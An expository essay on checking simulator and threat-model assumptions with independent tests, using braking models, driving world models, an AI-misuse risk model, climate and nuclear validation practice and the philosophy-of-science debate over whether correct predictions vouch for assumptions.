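# Independent testing of modelling assumptions before trusting simulator predictions in safety planning

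## Simulators, world models, threat models and what they assume

A simulator is a program that computes how a system and its surroundings would behave under stated conditions. Engineers use simulators to predict how a car will brake or how a robot arm will move, and safety teams use them to predict harm. A world model is a simulator learned from data, usually by a neural network, that predicts what follows from an action. Safety teams also use threat models, which are structured accounts of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what each step requires.

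Simulators, world models and threat models all rest on modelling assumptions, which are claims about the world that the model takes as given. Examples are that a road has a certain grip, that other drivers keep to their lanes, or that an attacker needs a stolen password. If an assumption is false, the prediction may be wrong too, and a wrong prediction can lead people to put a dangerous system on the road. Anyone who relies on such a model therefore has to ask what they must know about its assumptions before basing a safety decision on its predictions. It matters a lot whether the evidence for those assumptions comes from an independent test, which uses neither the model's predictions nor the data its builders fitted it to.

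Safety teams use models because they cannot observe many harms safely or often enough. United States aviation rules require that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one event in 114,155 aircraft-years, which is longer than any test programme flies. Makers of driverless cars face a milder form of the problem. Waymo's cars have covered nearly 200 million miles without a driver, yet the company still simulates tornadoes, elephants and trucks facing the wrong way because it finds such events almost impossible to capture at scale on real roads (Waymo, 2026).

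When engineers need a model because real data are scarce, the same scarcity makes the model hard to check. They can compare a model of braking on dry city streets with as many real stops as they like, but they have almost no data to check a model of a car encountering a tornado.

### A braking simulator

A car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow slows down at a rate of φ × g, where φ is the coefficient of adhesion (the grip between tyre and road, about 0.8 to 0.9 on dry asphalt) and g is the acceleration due to gravity. From a speed V, with a delay t before the brakes take hold, the textbook stopping distance is

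S = V × t + V² / (2 × φ × g)

At 90 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a friction coefficient φ of 0.8, the stopping distance is about 47 metres. Halving φ to 0.4 increases it to about 87 metres.

In *Experimental Investigation and Performance Evaluation of Automated Emergency Braking (AEB) Systems* (2025), researchers at the Russian vehicle institute NAMI and two Moscow universities tested a more detailed calculation of this kind, similar to those that automatic emergency braking systems run in real time. Its assumptions are in its structure, its parameters, its inputs and what it leaves out. The structure assumes that the brakes hold the tyres at or near the limit of their grip, so that deceleration equals φ × g, and uses a single φ for the whole stop, although grip varies with speed. The time the brake hardware needs to respond is a parameter, typically 0.2 to 0.4 seconds for hydraulic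 disc brakes, and an error of 0.2 seconds at 90 km/h moves the stopping point by 5 metres. The value of φ is an input, which the car does not measure directly but infers by a set of rules from the temperature, the wiper setting, recent anti-lock interventions and similar signals. To keep the calculation fast, the researchers left out air resistance, rolling resistance and suspension movement, among other things.

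Some of these assumptions matter more than others. Leaving out air resistance makes the computed distance slightly too long, which is the safe direction, but overestimating φ makes it too short.

Computed and measured distances differed by less than 3.5% on dry asphalt, wet asphalt and packed snow. But the cars stopped from low speeds in front of a stationary target, and one published trace starts at 25 km/h. By the textbook formula, with the same delay and dry-road grip as above, the delay accounts for about 40% of the stopping distance at 25 km/h and about 16% at 90 km/h. The grip term therefore matters much less in a low-speed test than in a motorway stop. The Moscow team limit their claim to urban driving and name uncertainty in predicting grip as the main source of scatter.

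### A video model of driving

Some world models produce video. The model in *X-World* (2026) takes recent footage from several cameras and the upcoming driving actions, and generates the footage that should follow. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a model that does this in a loop with driving software. The driving software chooses an action, such as turning the wheel. A separate program then updates the positions of everything in the scene, the video model generates the next camera frames, and the driving software uses them to choose its next action. NVIDIA trained the model on more than 21,000 hours of recorded driving from 15 countries.

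The assumptions here are harder to find because nobody wrote most of them down. One appears in the description of the structure, which says that the paths of other road users come from a source prepared in advance, such as a recording. Unless other software moves it, a car behind the test vehicle will keep following its recorded path even when the test vehicle brakes hard.

Another assumption concerns the learned parameters. The actions in NVIDIA's training data came from test drivers, so anyone who uses the model to test driving software assumes that what the network learned from people's manoeuvres also holds for the software's. This is least certain for violent manoeuvres, which test drivers presumably rarely make. *X-World* addresses the same kind of gap by collecting more samples of whatever its model does badly, such as hard acceleration.

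A user can request snow from NVIDIA's model with a text prompt, and the road will look snowy. But none of the model's inputs specifies how slippery the road is, so whether the car also takes longer to stop depends on the program that moves it.

Realistic-looking video is poor evidence that a world model gets vehicle dynamics right. In *VehDyn*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested 12 video world models on manoeuvres that included emergency braking and lane changes, at four levels of road grip. They recovered the car's motion from each generated video and compared it with a reference. Ten of the 12 models scored within 20% of the reference on the path the car took. None reached 92% of the reference score on dynamics, which covers whether the motion stays within the available grip and whether it changes correctly when the grip or speed changes. Visual quality scores were only weakly related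 to path or dynamics scores. The model that most often stayed within the grip limit ranked only sixth on dynamics overall, because its cars moved in a physically possible way but did not respond properly to changes in road grip.

The reference motion in this comparison comes from CarSim, an established simulator of vehicle dynamics. Wang and colleagues therefore measured learned models against a more trusted model and left the comparison with real driving to future work.

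### A threat model of a cyberattack

Murray and colleagues, most of whose examples come from cyberattacks that use language models, treat misuse as a chain of events. They estimate how many groups carry out a given type of attack, how often each group tries in a year, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a completed attack does. In the simplest case the expected yearly damage is

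R = N × A × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × D

where N is the number of groups, A the attempts per group, pₖ the chance that step k succeeds once the earlier steps have, and D the damage per successful attack.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 groups each attempt ten attacks a year, and that an attack has five steps that must all succeed, each with a 0.5 chance. About 16 attacks a year would succeed. If the true chance at each step were 0.6, about 39 would. A modest error in the same direction at every step more than doubles the result. In the actual method, experts give a range for each quantity instead of a single figure, and a computer samples from the ranges many times to produce a spread of outcomes.

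The structural assumption is that an attack requires the listed steps. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), models these steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. An attacker who finds a way round one of the steps falls outside the model. The parameters are the probabilities, which rest heavily on expert judgement because there is little data on harm traceable to the use of AI systems. Biological weapons are a partial exception, since the lack of attacks in recent years at least puts an upper bound on the risk.

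The model takes the AI system's contribution as an input, measured through indicators such as benchmark scores. This makes the large assumption that a score on test problems translates into help with a real attack. Murray and colleagues themselves criticise existing company frameworks for relying on imperfect measures of capability. They also leave out diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption, and the total excludes any attack scenario that the modellers did not select.

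One claimed advantage of quantified forecasts is that they can be visibly wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures do not change, someone can open a review. The mismatch would show that some step in the modelling was wrong, but not which one.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

People often confuse the standard engineering terms for approving a model. *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (US Department of Defense, 2024) gives the current official American definitions.

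Verification establishes that the program matches its developer's description and specifications. If a programmer feeds kilometres per hour into a formula that needs metres per second, verification should catch the error, whether or not the formula is a good one. Validation assesses how well the model matches the world. DoD defines it as a matter of degree, judged "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Accreditation is the official decision that a model is acceptable for a particular purpose, made by the organisation or person who approves that use. The evidence above might justify accrediting a braking model for city streets but not for motorways.

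Sometimes people other than a model's users decide whether it is valid. For example, the Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision for models of foreign forces. DoD also requires teams to record a model's assumptions, its limitations and the risks of using it. This is useful, but a list of assumptions can be complete even if no one has tested them.

### What agreement with data can establish

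In *Testing ecological models*, the ecologist Edward Rykiel (1996) distinguished between validating a model's operation and validating its theoretical content, which is the set of causes and assumptions inside it. To test the operation, one runs the model and compares its output with observations, whatever mechanisms it contains. Rykiel held that a model's operation can pass such a test, but its theory is always provisional. He wrote that a model does not need correct mechanisms to predict well, an idea he traced to another ecologist, Hal Caswell, who had argued in 1976 that the same model might be validated as a predictor and refuted as science. A model with sound theory can also predict badly.

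So a false assumption is not always a defect. Rykiel allowed modellers to leave out processes they know to be real if they justify doing so, and the braking model's missing air resistance is one such omission. He objected to the bare claim that a model "has been validated". He wanted modellers to state the model's purpose, the criteria for passing and the context, and he thought they overlooked the context most often because it contains unstated assumptions. For example, a model of the vegetation on Mount Saint Helens might assume that the volcano will not erupt, in which case tests in years without an eruption could validate it only for such years.

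In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) discussed models that governments use in decisions such as where to bury nuclear waste, and argued that nobody can show such a model to be true. Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where the symbols have fixed meanings and nothing from outside can interfere. A groundwater model is open because nobody knows the properties of the rock at every point, the model averages over details smaller than its grid, and the measurements rest on assumptions of their own, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses.

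If a prediction fails, the main theory or any of the auxiliary hypotheses may be wrong. A successful prediction does not prove that the model is correct, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel each other, often with no way for the modeller to notice. Treating success as proof is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Someone who promises to stay at home if it rains may also stay at home in sunshine, so a visitor who finds them in cannot conclude that it is raining. On this view, agreement with observations still confirms a model to a degree, and more so as the observations grow in number and variety.

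The record of groundwater models suggests that the worry is practical as well as logical. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five cases in which researchers later compared forecasts with what happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, usually because the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not foreseen a change in conditions. Five cases is a small sample, and researchers may be more inclined to revisit a forecast that looks wrong, but these cases show that a model can match past data well and still predict poorly.

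Rykiel replied that Oreskes and her colleagues had read too much into the word "validate". Engineers routinely validate models for practical purposes, he argued, and working devices show that they can. He saw no reason to prefer "confirm", which the dictionary treats as a synonym, and thought it better to teach policymakers the technical meaning. He seems to be right about the vocabulary. His appeal to working devices is less help to a safety team, because it draws on fields where engineers can build something and try it. A team planning for a car in a tornado or a new kind of cyberattack hopes to avoid that kind of trial. Oreskes and her colleagues argue that where public safety is at stake, the modeller must show how far the model corresponds to the world and where that correspondence ends. If there are no outcomes yet to compare with the predictions, the team has to test the model's assumptions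 instead.

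## Why a correct prediction does not vouch for the assumptions

Testing a model's assumptions one at a time takes work, and there is a serious argument that a team whose predictions are correct can skip it. Economists have debated this argument since 1953, because many of their models rest on assumptions that look plainly false, for example that every firm knows how to maximise its profits.

### Friedman's case for judging a theory by its predictions

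The economist Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953, reprinted in Daniel Hausman's *The Philosophy of Economics*, 2007) that a theory should be judged by how accurately it predicts the kind of event economists want it to explain. He thought it was a mistake to also test the theory by comparing its assumptions with reality.

Friedman's first example is the law of falling bodies, which says that a body dropped in a vacuum falls ½gt² in time t. People also use the formula for balls dropped from roofs, where the air pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch. Someone could test the "assumption" of a vacuum by measuring the pressure, but they couldn't tell from the measurement alone whether 15 is close enough to zero. It is close enough for a compact ball, because the formula gives nearly the right time, but not for a feather. The formula is noticeably less accurate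 for a ball dropped from an aircraft at 30,000 feet than for one dropped from a roof, even though the air at that height is thinner and so closer to a vacuum. Friedman concluded that the only way to find out whether an assumption is a good enough approximation is to see whether the predictions are good enough. In his words, "the two supposedly independent tests thus reduce to one test".

Friedman also thought that a useful theory needs assumptions that are false as descriptions, because it explains a lot with a little. A complete account of the wheat market would include the colour of each trader's eyes. Economists ignore eye colour but not the traders' costs, and Friedman argued that they can justify this choice only by comparing how well they predict with each factor and without it, since both are real features of traders. Critics who demand "more realistic" assumptions are therefore already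 relying on predictions to decide which kinds of realism matter.

Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by assuming that he knows the mathematics of colliding balls and calculates each angle instantly. The player does neither, but he would not be an expert if his shots differed much from the calculated ones. Similarly, firms that stray too far from maximising their profits tend to go out of business, so the survivors behave roughly as if they had done the calculations. Friedman therefore gave little weight to surveys that asked businessmen how they set prices, which he compared to testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians why they have lived so long.

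Friedman's argument applies to simulators too. If a braking simulator has correctly predicted thousands of stops, then on his view a critic who complains that its tyre model is crude should produce a simulator that predicts better.

### Hausman's used car

In *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992), Hausman argued that checking some of a theory's predictions is not the only way to judge it, even if a good theory is simply one that predicts well in its own field. He compared this to buying a used car. A good used car is one that drives safely, cheaply and comfortably, but buyers do not rely on a test drive alone. They would have no reason to inspect the engine if they could observe everything the car will ever do, but a test drive shows only a small sample of that, so a mechanic's inspection can add useful information. The inspection is most useful when the buyer plans to use the car in new conditions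 or when it has broken down.

Hausman accepted that parts can be imperfect. A broken air conditioner hardly matters in Alaska, and a friend's old Mustang that has run without trouble for seven years needs less inspection than a stranger's car. Similarly, if a simulator has a long record of accurate predictions on dry city streets, a team has good reason to use it there, but much less reason to trust its predictions about a car in a tornado.

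Friedman conceded that people sometimes have to judge a theory before anyone can test its predictions properly, and must then rely on weaker evidence, such as how well the same assumption has worked in other theories. He also accepted that success for one purpose does not guarantee success for another. A theory might predict how a few large firms will set their prices without predicting whether prosecutors will find evidence of a conspiracy between them. Friedman treated the lack of a proper test as a complication, but teams that model rare or catastrophic harms face this problem all the time.

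Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued in 1963 that economists were in this position more often than they admitted. Friedman's supporters claimed that market prices and quantities match those that would maximise firms' profits. Simon pointed out that nobody had observed this, and he could not imagine how anyone would, since a tester, like the firms, would be unable to work out the ideal price. If so, economists had reason to believe the prediction only if it followed from well-supported assumptions about how businessmen behave. But one of their assumptions was that businessmen can do the necessary calculations, and Simon thought the evidence was heavily against it.

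Simon proposed that a model's conclusions will be approximately right if real conditions are close enough to the assumed ones. This gives modellers a reason to measure the conditions, but how close they must be depends on the consequences of an error. A one-metre error in a 45-metre stopping distance is small, but it matters if a pedestrian is standing in that metre.

### A pragmatic defence of Friedman

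Deichsel and Pyka (2009), in *A Pragmatic Reading of Friedman's Methodological Essay*, argue that Hausman attacked a position Friedman never held, that assumptions are irrelevant. Friedman asked whether assumptions were good enough approximations for the purpose, and Hausman asks much the same thing. On their reading, Friedman opposed the general demand for more realism, which takes effort and does not automatically produce better models.

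Deichsel and Pyka conclude that realistic assumptions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good theory. They support this with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which black and white stones on a chequerboard represent the residents of an American city. A stone moves to a free square if too few of its neighbours share its colour. Even if the required share is only 30%, the board becomes segregated within a few rounds. The model gives a striking account of how mild preferences can produce extreme results, although a chequerboard is an unrealistic representation of a city.

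Friedman and Hausman both wanted adequate approximations, as Deichsel and Pyka rightly say, but they disagreed about how to recognise one. Friedman thought only the predictions could settle it, while Hausman thought people could also learn something by examining the assumption itself. Deichsel and Pyka side with Friedman partly because they expect an assumption that wrongly ignores an important factor to cause wrong predictions, probably quite soon, after which modellers will drop it. This is plausible for a model that faces frequent and varied tests, but much less so if tests are rare or a second error hides the first.

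### Adequacy for a purpose

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, thinks evaluators should test the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. A model is adequate in this sense if a certain kind of user, applying it by a certain method in certain circumstances, is very likely to achieve that purpose. She thinks it misguided to ask whether the data confirm the model as a whole, because modellers usually know from the outset that some of their assumptions are false. She also worries that people who regard a model as "confirmed" will extend their trust to results that the evidence does not support.

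One of her examples is a model of storm surges, the local rises in sea level that hurricanes cause. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center use it to predict whether the sea will exceed dangerous levels at given places on the American coast within 48 hours, in circumstances that include working computers and a climate like today's. If the climate changes enough, past success no longer shows that the model is adequate. A model can also be adequate for one question but not another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, a 2022 conference paper on climate models, describes how scientists gave some models less weight or excluded them when estimating future warming, but not when estimating certain other variables.

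Evaluators can sometimes test a model's adequacy directly, by using it for its purpose many times and counting the successes. This works for a model that predicts the output of wind turbines. It isn't an acceptable way to test a model of how radioactive material would spread from a breached reactor, because the data would have to come from real releases. Scientists can instead check how well the model simulates the spread of other materials in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor is among hills, Parker thinks that success may provide only weak support for the model's adequacy.

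Parker's account also raises a difficulty for anyone who tests assumptions separately. A model can be adequate because all its errors are small, or because its larger errors reliably cancel out. So if an assumption fails a test, the model may still be fit for use in conditions where the errors cancel. She also allows for a stricter purpose, making correct predictions for roughly the right reasons. A team that expects to use a simulator outside the conditions in which it was checked would do well to adopt this purpose, because the errors may stop cancelling when conditions change.

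### Two errors that cancel in a braking simulator

The stopping-distance formula from the previous section shows how this happens. For a car with a human driver, a common way to write it is

d = vt + v² / (2μg)

where t now runs from the moment an obstacle appears until the brakes take hold, μ is the grip that the earlier formula called φ, and g is 9.81 m/s². Suppose that in reality t is 1.0 second and μ is 0.8. At 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, the car travels 20 metres before it begins to brake and 25.5 metres while braking, so it stops in 45.5 metres.

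The simulator's builders wrongly assume a delay of 0.5 seconds. They then calibrate the simulator by adjusting μ until its output matches stops measured on a test track at 20 m/s. With the wrong delay, the simulated car travels only 10 metres before braking, so the builders set μ to 0.575 to get the other 35.5 metres from braking. The simulator now predicts the measured 45.5 metres, although both of its parameters are wrong. When the effects of two or more false assumptions cancel in this way and the prediction comes out right, the errors are called compensating errors.

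| Conditions | True distance | Simulated distance | Simulator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 16.4 m | 13.9 m | 2.5 m too short |
| 20 m/s | 45.5 m | 45.5 m | almost none |
| 30 m/s | 87.3 m | 94.8 m | about 7 m too long |
| 20 m/s, delay doubled | 65.5 m | 55.5 m | 10 m too short |

The errors cancel only near 20 m/s because the distance travelled during the delay grows in proportion to speed, while the braking distance grows with its square. Below 20 m/s the missing delay is the larger error, so the simulator predicts stopping distances that are too short. The shortfall is greatest at about 10 m/s (36 km/h), a normal speed in a town. If a child steps out 15 metres ahead at that speed, the simulated car stops about a metre away, but the real car hits the child.

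The errors can also stop cancelling when the speed stays the same. The last row of the table represents a distracted driver who takes twice as long to react. The team doubles the delay in the simulator from 0.5 to 1.0 seconds, but the real delay rises from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds, so the prediction is now 10 metres too short.

More stops at 20 m/s (72 km/h) would not reveal the fault, and neither would splitting the data. Modellers often calibrate a model on one part of their data and test it on the rest, to check that it has not merely fitted chance features of the first part. But if all the stops took place at about 20 m/s, the simulator will predict the second part as well as it matched the first. It would even pass at somewhat different speeds. From about 62 to 84 km/h, its predictions are within 3.5% of the true distance, the margin that the Moscow researchers reported for their more detailed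 calculation.

The team can find the fault by timing the reaction directly, filming drivers as an obstacle appears and recording when the brakes take hold. They will measure a delay of about 1.0 second where the simulator has 0.5, and no choice of μ can hide the difference. Once the builders enter the correct delay, they can recalibrate μ from the same stops at 20 m/s, which gives 0.8.

### The Duhem problem

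Suppose that instead of timing the drivers, the team runs some stops at 10 m/s and finds the simulator's predictions 2.5 metres too short. The team can't tell from this result what is wrong. It could be the delay, the grip, the formula, the speedometer or the tape measure. Oreskes and her colleagues described this difficulty with failed predictions, which philosophers call the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem.

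Blaming the wrong assumption can make matters worse. If the team keeps the delay at 0.5 seconds and recalibrates μ to the stops at 10 m/s, they get a value of about 0.45. The simulator's stopping distance is now right at 10 m/s but 10 metres too long at 20 m/s. They might then decide that grip depends on speed, which is true of real tyres, and use 0.45 at 10 m/s, 0.57 at 20 and 0.63 at 30. The simulator now predicts all these stops correctly, which makes the false delay harder to detect. A tyre engineer might still be suspicious, because these values rise with speed, while grip generally falls. She would be checking the assumption against what she knows about tyres, without using the simulator's predictions.

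Large models have many more parts that could cause an error. Parker (2024), in a handbook chapter also called *Model Evaluation*, lists obstacles for evaluators, including scarce observations, opaque models, and holism, meaning that evaluators often cannot assess one part of a model without considering the others.

### Lloyd on fit, variety and independent support

Philosophers had concentrated on whether a model's output matches the data, which Lloyd (1987) called "fit". In *Confirmation of Ecological and Evolutionary Models*, she found that biologists also rely on variety of evidence and independent support for the model's assumptions.

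Variety matters because modellers usually claim that a model works over a wide range. Lloyd compared a model that fits ten populations of 1,000 animals each with one that fits ten populations ranging from 1 to 1,000,000. Both have ten successes, but if modellers claim that both cover the whole range, the second has better support. In the braking example, stops at several speeds provide the same kind of variety. If the formula is right and the builders allow both t and μ to change, accurate measurements at two speeds are enough to recover the true values, because they give two equations in two unknowns. But the speeds need to be well apart, because at 19 and 21 m/s the faulty simulator is wrong by only half a metre, which ordinary scatter could hide.

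Independent support comes from testing an assumption apart from the model's output. Models of population genetics, which predict how common each version of a gene will become, often include a mutation rate. Biologists can measure this rate without relying on the model's predictions, traditionally by breeding organisms and counting the mutations. Many of these models also assume that the animals mate at random. That assumption is not in the basic equation, but Lloyd notes that evidence of certain genetic types in a population breeding only with each other would undermine the model's application to that population.

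In 1987, Lloyd described what biologists treat as good evidence and left its justification for later work. She made a stronger claim about climate models in *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models* (Lloyd, 2010), where she wrote that independent support "anchors the models in the world completely independently from their success in prediction". In one of her examples, ground and satellite instruments confirmed that the models' estimates of water vapour were in the right range.

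Climate models also show why assumptions need independent support. *Confirmation and Climate Models* (Lloyd and Parker, 2009) discusses climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl's study of 11 models. The models differed by up to a factor of three in the effect of aerosols, the fine particles that mostly cool the planet, and by a factor of two in how strongly the climate responds to a change. Yet they all reproduced twentieth-century temperatures well. Since the real climate has only one value for each quantity, most of these models must have contained errors that offset each other.

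Kiehl did not conclude that the models were useless for projecting future warming, because he expected greenhouse gases to have a much larger effect in future, making the disagreement over aerosols matter less. Lloyd agreed, and argued that models that share an account of greenhouse gases but differ elsewhere support that account. This seems reasonable, but the reassurance comes from knowledge of greenhouse gases and their likely growth. The match with past temperatures could not provide it, because all 11 models matched despite disagreeing about aerosols.

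A model's match with data is better evidence for the model when modellers did not use those data to develop it. Modellers often adjust climate models to match the temperature record, and critics often raise this as an objection. Lloyd answers with a study of the tropopause, the boundary between the lower and upper atmosphere. Models simulated the change in its height well, although their builders had not used that information to develop them. This is still a test of the whole model's output, so it does not show which assumptions are right.

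Lloyd and Parker also discuss a procedure proposed by the climate scientists David Randall and Bruce Wielicki for processes too small for a model to simulate directly, such as the formation of individual clouds. Modellers represent these with simplified formulas. Randall and Wielicki would derive each formula from observations, test it under many different conditions and then leave it unchanged while testing the whole model. This prevents modellers from adjusting the cloud formula to hide an error elsewhere. In the braking example, the builders would measure grip separately and fix μ at 0.8 before comparing stopping distances. The false delay would make the predicted stopping distance 10 metres too short at 20 m/s, and the builders could not remove the error by changing μ.

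### A working definition of an independent test

Lloyd's account suggests a definition that a safety team can apply, although she does not state it in this form and it is not standard. An independent test of an assumption uses neither the model's predictions nor the data used to fit the model, so errors elsewhere in the model cannot produce a pass. A test that uses either one is not independent. For example, timing drivers tests the assumed delay independently, but comparing stopping distances does not, however many stops the team measures, because the comparison uses the model's predictions.

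How independent a test is depends on its route, data, instrument and tester. The route is the path from the evidence to the assumption. If it passes through the model's output, other assumptions can affect the result. Comparing one simulator with another is also an indirect route, because the two may share the same mistake.

Builders who calibrated the delay to a set of reaction times cannot use those same times to test it. Fresh data can be unsuitable too. In *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, Bokulich and Parker (2021) argue that data are a product of inquiry and should be judged by their fitness for a particular purpose. Reaction times from volunteers who know that an obstacle is coming may suit a study of reflexes but be too short for a model of ordinary drivers. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) objects that this standard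 can fail when the people who produce data are separate from those who use them, using research on microbial communities as an example. The same problem can arise when a team takes its friction values from a published table without knowing how they were measured.

Measurements can also depend on assumptions. Suppose the team measures the delay from the car's log, which starts timing when the software registers an obstacle. If the simulator also ignores the time before that moment, the measured and simulated delays will match, but both will be too short. Lloyd describes how marine biologists estimated the rate at which plankton take up nutrients by measuring the total uptake after many hours and assuming a steady rate. In one later experiment, the plankton had finished within two hours, so a measurement after 24 hours would have given a nitrogen turnover rate that was wrong by a factor of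 about ten.

It matters who runs a test, because people who want a model to pass may repeat a bad trial until it comes out well, or stop looking once they have a good result. Outsiders have less reason to do this. But outside review, by people who did not build the model, is different from an independent test. An outside laboratory that repeats the stops at 20 m/s will confirm the faulty simulator's predictions, while an employee who times the drivers will find the error.

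Whether a test is independent depends on its route and data, and the instrument and tester affect how much to trust the result. A test that isn't independent can still be worth running, because a team that has measured every part of a simulator separately may have left something out or joined the parts incorrectly, and it needs to compare the whole simulator with reality to find out.

### How far each result should change a belief

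Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference measurable. For a test that an assumption passes,

new belief = (b × p) / (b × p + (1 − b) × q)

where b is the earlier belief that the assumption is true, p is the chance of a pass if it is true and q is the chance of a pass if it is false.

Suppose a team gives the assumed delay a 0.5 probability of being right (all figures here are invented). The simulator has a 0.9 chance of predicting a stop correctly if the delay is right, and still a 0.6 chance if it is wrong, because calibration may have compensated for the error. A correct prediction therefore raises the probability that the delay is right from 0.5 to only 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. If the team times the drivers instead, the assumed delay has a 0.9 chance of passing if it is right but only a 0.1 chance if it is wrong, so a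 pass raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

When the two kinds of evidence conflict, the independent test should usually count for more. If a correct prediction has raised the team's belief that the delay is right to 0.6, and the delay then fails the timing test, that belief should drop to about 0.14. The correct prediction was weak evidence because a simulator with the wrong delay would probably have made it too. If the simulator only reproduces the data the team used to calibrate it, p and q are almost equal and the belief should hardly move from 0.5.

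Six correct predictions would raise the belief above 0.9 if each were an independent trial with the same chances, but repeated stops at 20 m/s are not independent. Once the builders have made the errors cancel at that speed, one success makes the next almost certain whether or not the delay is right. Lloyd cites a result by the philosopher Branden Fitelson that two pieces of supporting evidence are stronger together than either is alone if the support from one does not depend on whether the other has already been observed. Stops at very different speeds come closer to meeting that condition.

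The independent test has an advantage only if q is low, which requires precise measurement. Lloyd reports a warning by the ecologists Toft and Shea that researchers sometimes conclude that an effect does not exist because they did not find it with a weak test. If the team times drivers so roughly that a wrong delay still passes 60% of the time, q is 0.6 again. The test is still independent, but a pass raises the belief in the assumed delay only to 0.6, as a correct prediction does.

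## Measuring a simulator's parts separately

The most direct independent test of an assumption is to measure the quantity it describes, as in the example of timing drivers' reactions. In a component test, engineers run one part of a system on its own and check that it behaves as the model assumes. Nuclear engineers rely on these tests because they can't break the main cooling pipe of a working reactor to find out how hot its fuel would get.

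### Separate-effects and integral-effects tests

When a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, coolant escapes and the fuel heats up until emergency systems refill the core. Companies that want to build or run a reactor in the United States must calculate what would happen in such an accident. One of the main results is the highest temperature of the cladding, the metal tubing around the fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advises companies on these calculations in *Regulatory Guide 1.203* (2005). A companion document, *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), describes what NRC reviewers should check.

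The computer models start from equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. These equations are exact but incomplete, because they contain more unknowns than there are equations. Engineers complete them with formulas called closure relationships, which describe, for example, how quickly heat passes from a hot surface into water. Many of these formulas come from experiments, and they often hold over a much narrower range of conditions than the equations they complete. For example, in Newton's law of cooling, heat flow is proportional to the temperature difference between a surface and the surrounding fluid. A model that relies on this law will go wrong if the surface gets so hot that radiation carries away much of the heat.

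Engineers check a closure relationship with a separate-effects test, which isolates a single phenomenon. They might pump water through one heated tube and measure how fast the tube cools. In an integral-effects test, they run a replica, usually small, of the whole cooling system and compare its behaviour with the model's predictions. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency collects results from many laboratories in its *CSNI Code Validation Matrix of Separate Effects Test Data* and keeps a similar collection for integral tests.

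A separate-effects test is independent in the sense defined earlier if it compares one formula with measurements that nobody used to fit it, because errors elsewhere in the model then can't produce a pass. Lecture slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, list several advantages of such tests, including less chance of errors cancelling out, clear boundary conditions, and instruments chosen for one phenomenon.

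An integral-effects test compares measurements with the output of the whole model, so it does not independently test any single assumption. In an NRC example from the stage of an accident when water is refilling the core, a model predicted the peak cladding temperature well but mispredicted the void fraction, which is the share of the volume that steam occupies. Steam cools fuel much less effectively than water, so this error should have affected the predicted temperature, and presumably another error cancelled it. The NRC warns reviewers that in such cases someone has often tuned the model to an integral experiment.

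Even so, the NRC asks for both kinds of test, because accurate formulas do not guarantee an accurate model. For example, steam rising from the core can hold back the water coming down to refill it, and an experiment on either flow alone would not show this. The NRC also wants developers to compare every important measured variable with the model's prediction, which makes compensating errors easier to notice. In the braking example, a team that recorded where the car begins to slow, as well as where it stops, would notice the false delay.

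These checks are needed even when some assumptions are cautious. The NRC points out that a pessimistic value in one part of a model doesn't make the whole model pessimistic, because other parts may err in the dangerous direction. The faulty braking simulator cautiously assumes less grip than the road has, but its stopping distances at town speeds are still too short.

### What a rain setting assumes

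Makers of automated cars need to know how well their sensors work in rain. Natural rain is unpredictable, so they often test under nozzles that spray water over a track. In this work, "simulated rain" means this real water. If a sensor stops detecting a pedestrian when the nozzles are set to 30 millimetres per hour, a team may enter that figure in its driving simulator as the rainfall rate at which the sensor fails.

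The team would then be assuming that the machine's rain matches the intensity on its dial and falls evenly, that its drops resemble those in natural rain of the same intensity, and that the sensor responds to both kinds of rain in the same way. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, tested these assumptions at a covered single-lane test track.

Even the rainfall rate set on a facility's dial can be far from the rate it produces. Xia and colleagues cite measurements that the European ROADVIEW project made at two other facilities. At CARISSMA in Germany, settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h, so the heaviest setting produced 38% less rain than it should have. At the PAVIN chamber in France, a setting of 17 mm/h produced about 19 mm/h, and a setting of 175 mm/h produced about 139 mm/h.

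For their own experiment, Xia and colleagues used a single setting, which the facility calls drizzle. They measured the rain at 45 points in the 2.4 by 7.2 metre area under one group of three nozzles. They used a disdrometer, which shines a laser through the rain and calculates each drop's size and speed from how it interrupts the beam. This gave them the rain's intensity at each point and a grid of how many drops had each combination of size and speed.

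They compared these grids with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain, which a similar instrument had recorded over a year in Zhengzhou, China. In natural rain, larger drops fall faster. The drops followed this pattern at some points under the nozzles, but at others many drops were small and slow, and size had little relation to speed. The team suggest that the nozzles break the water up too finely or that their sprays overlap badly.

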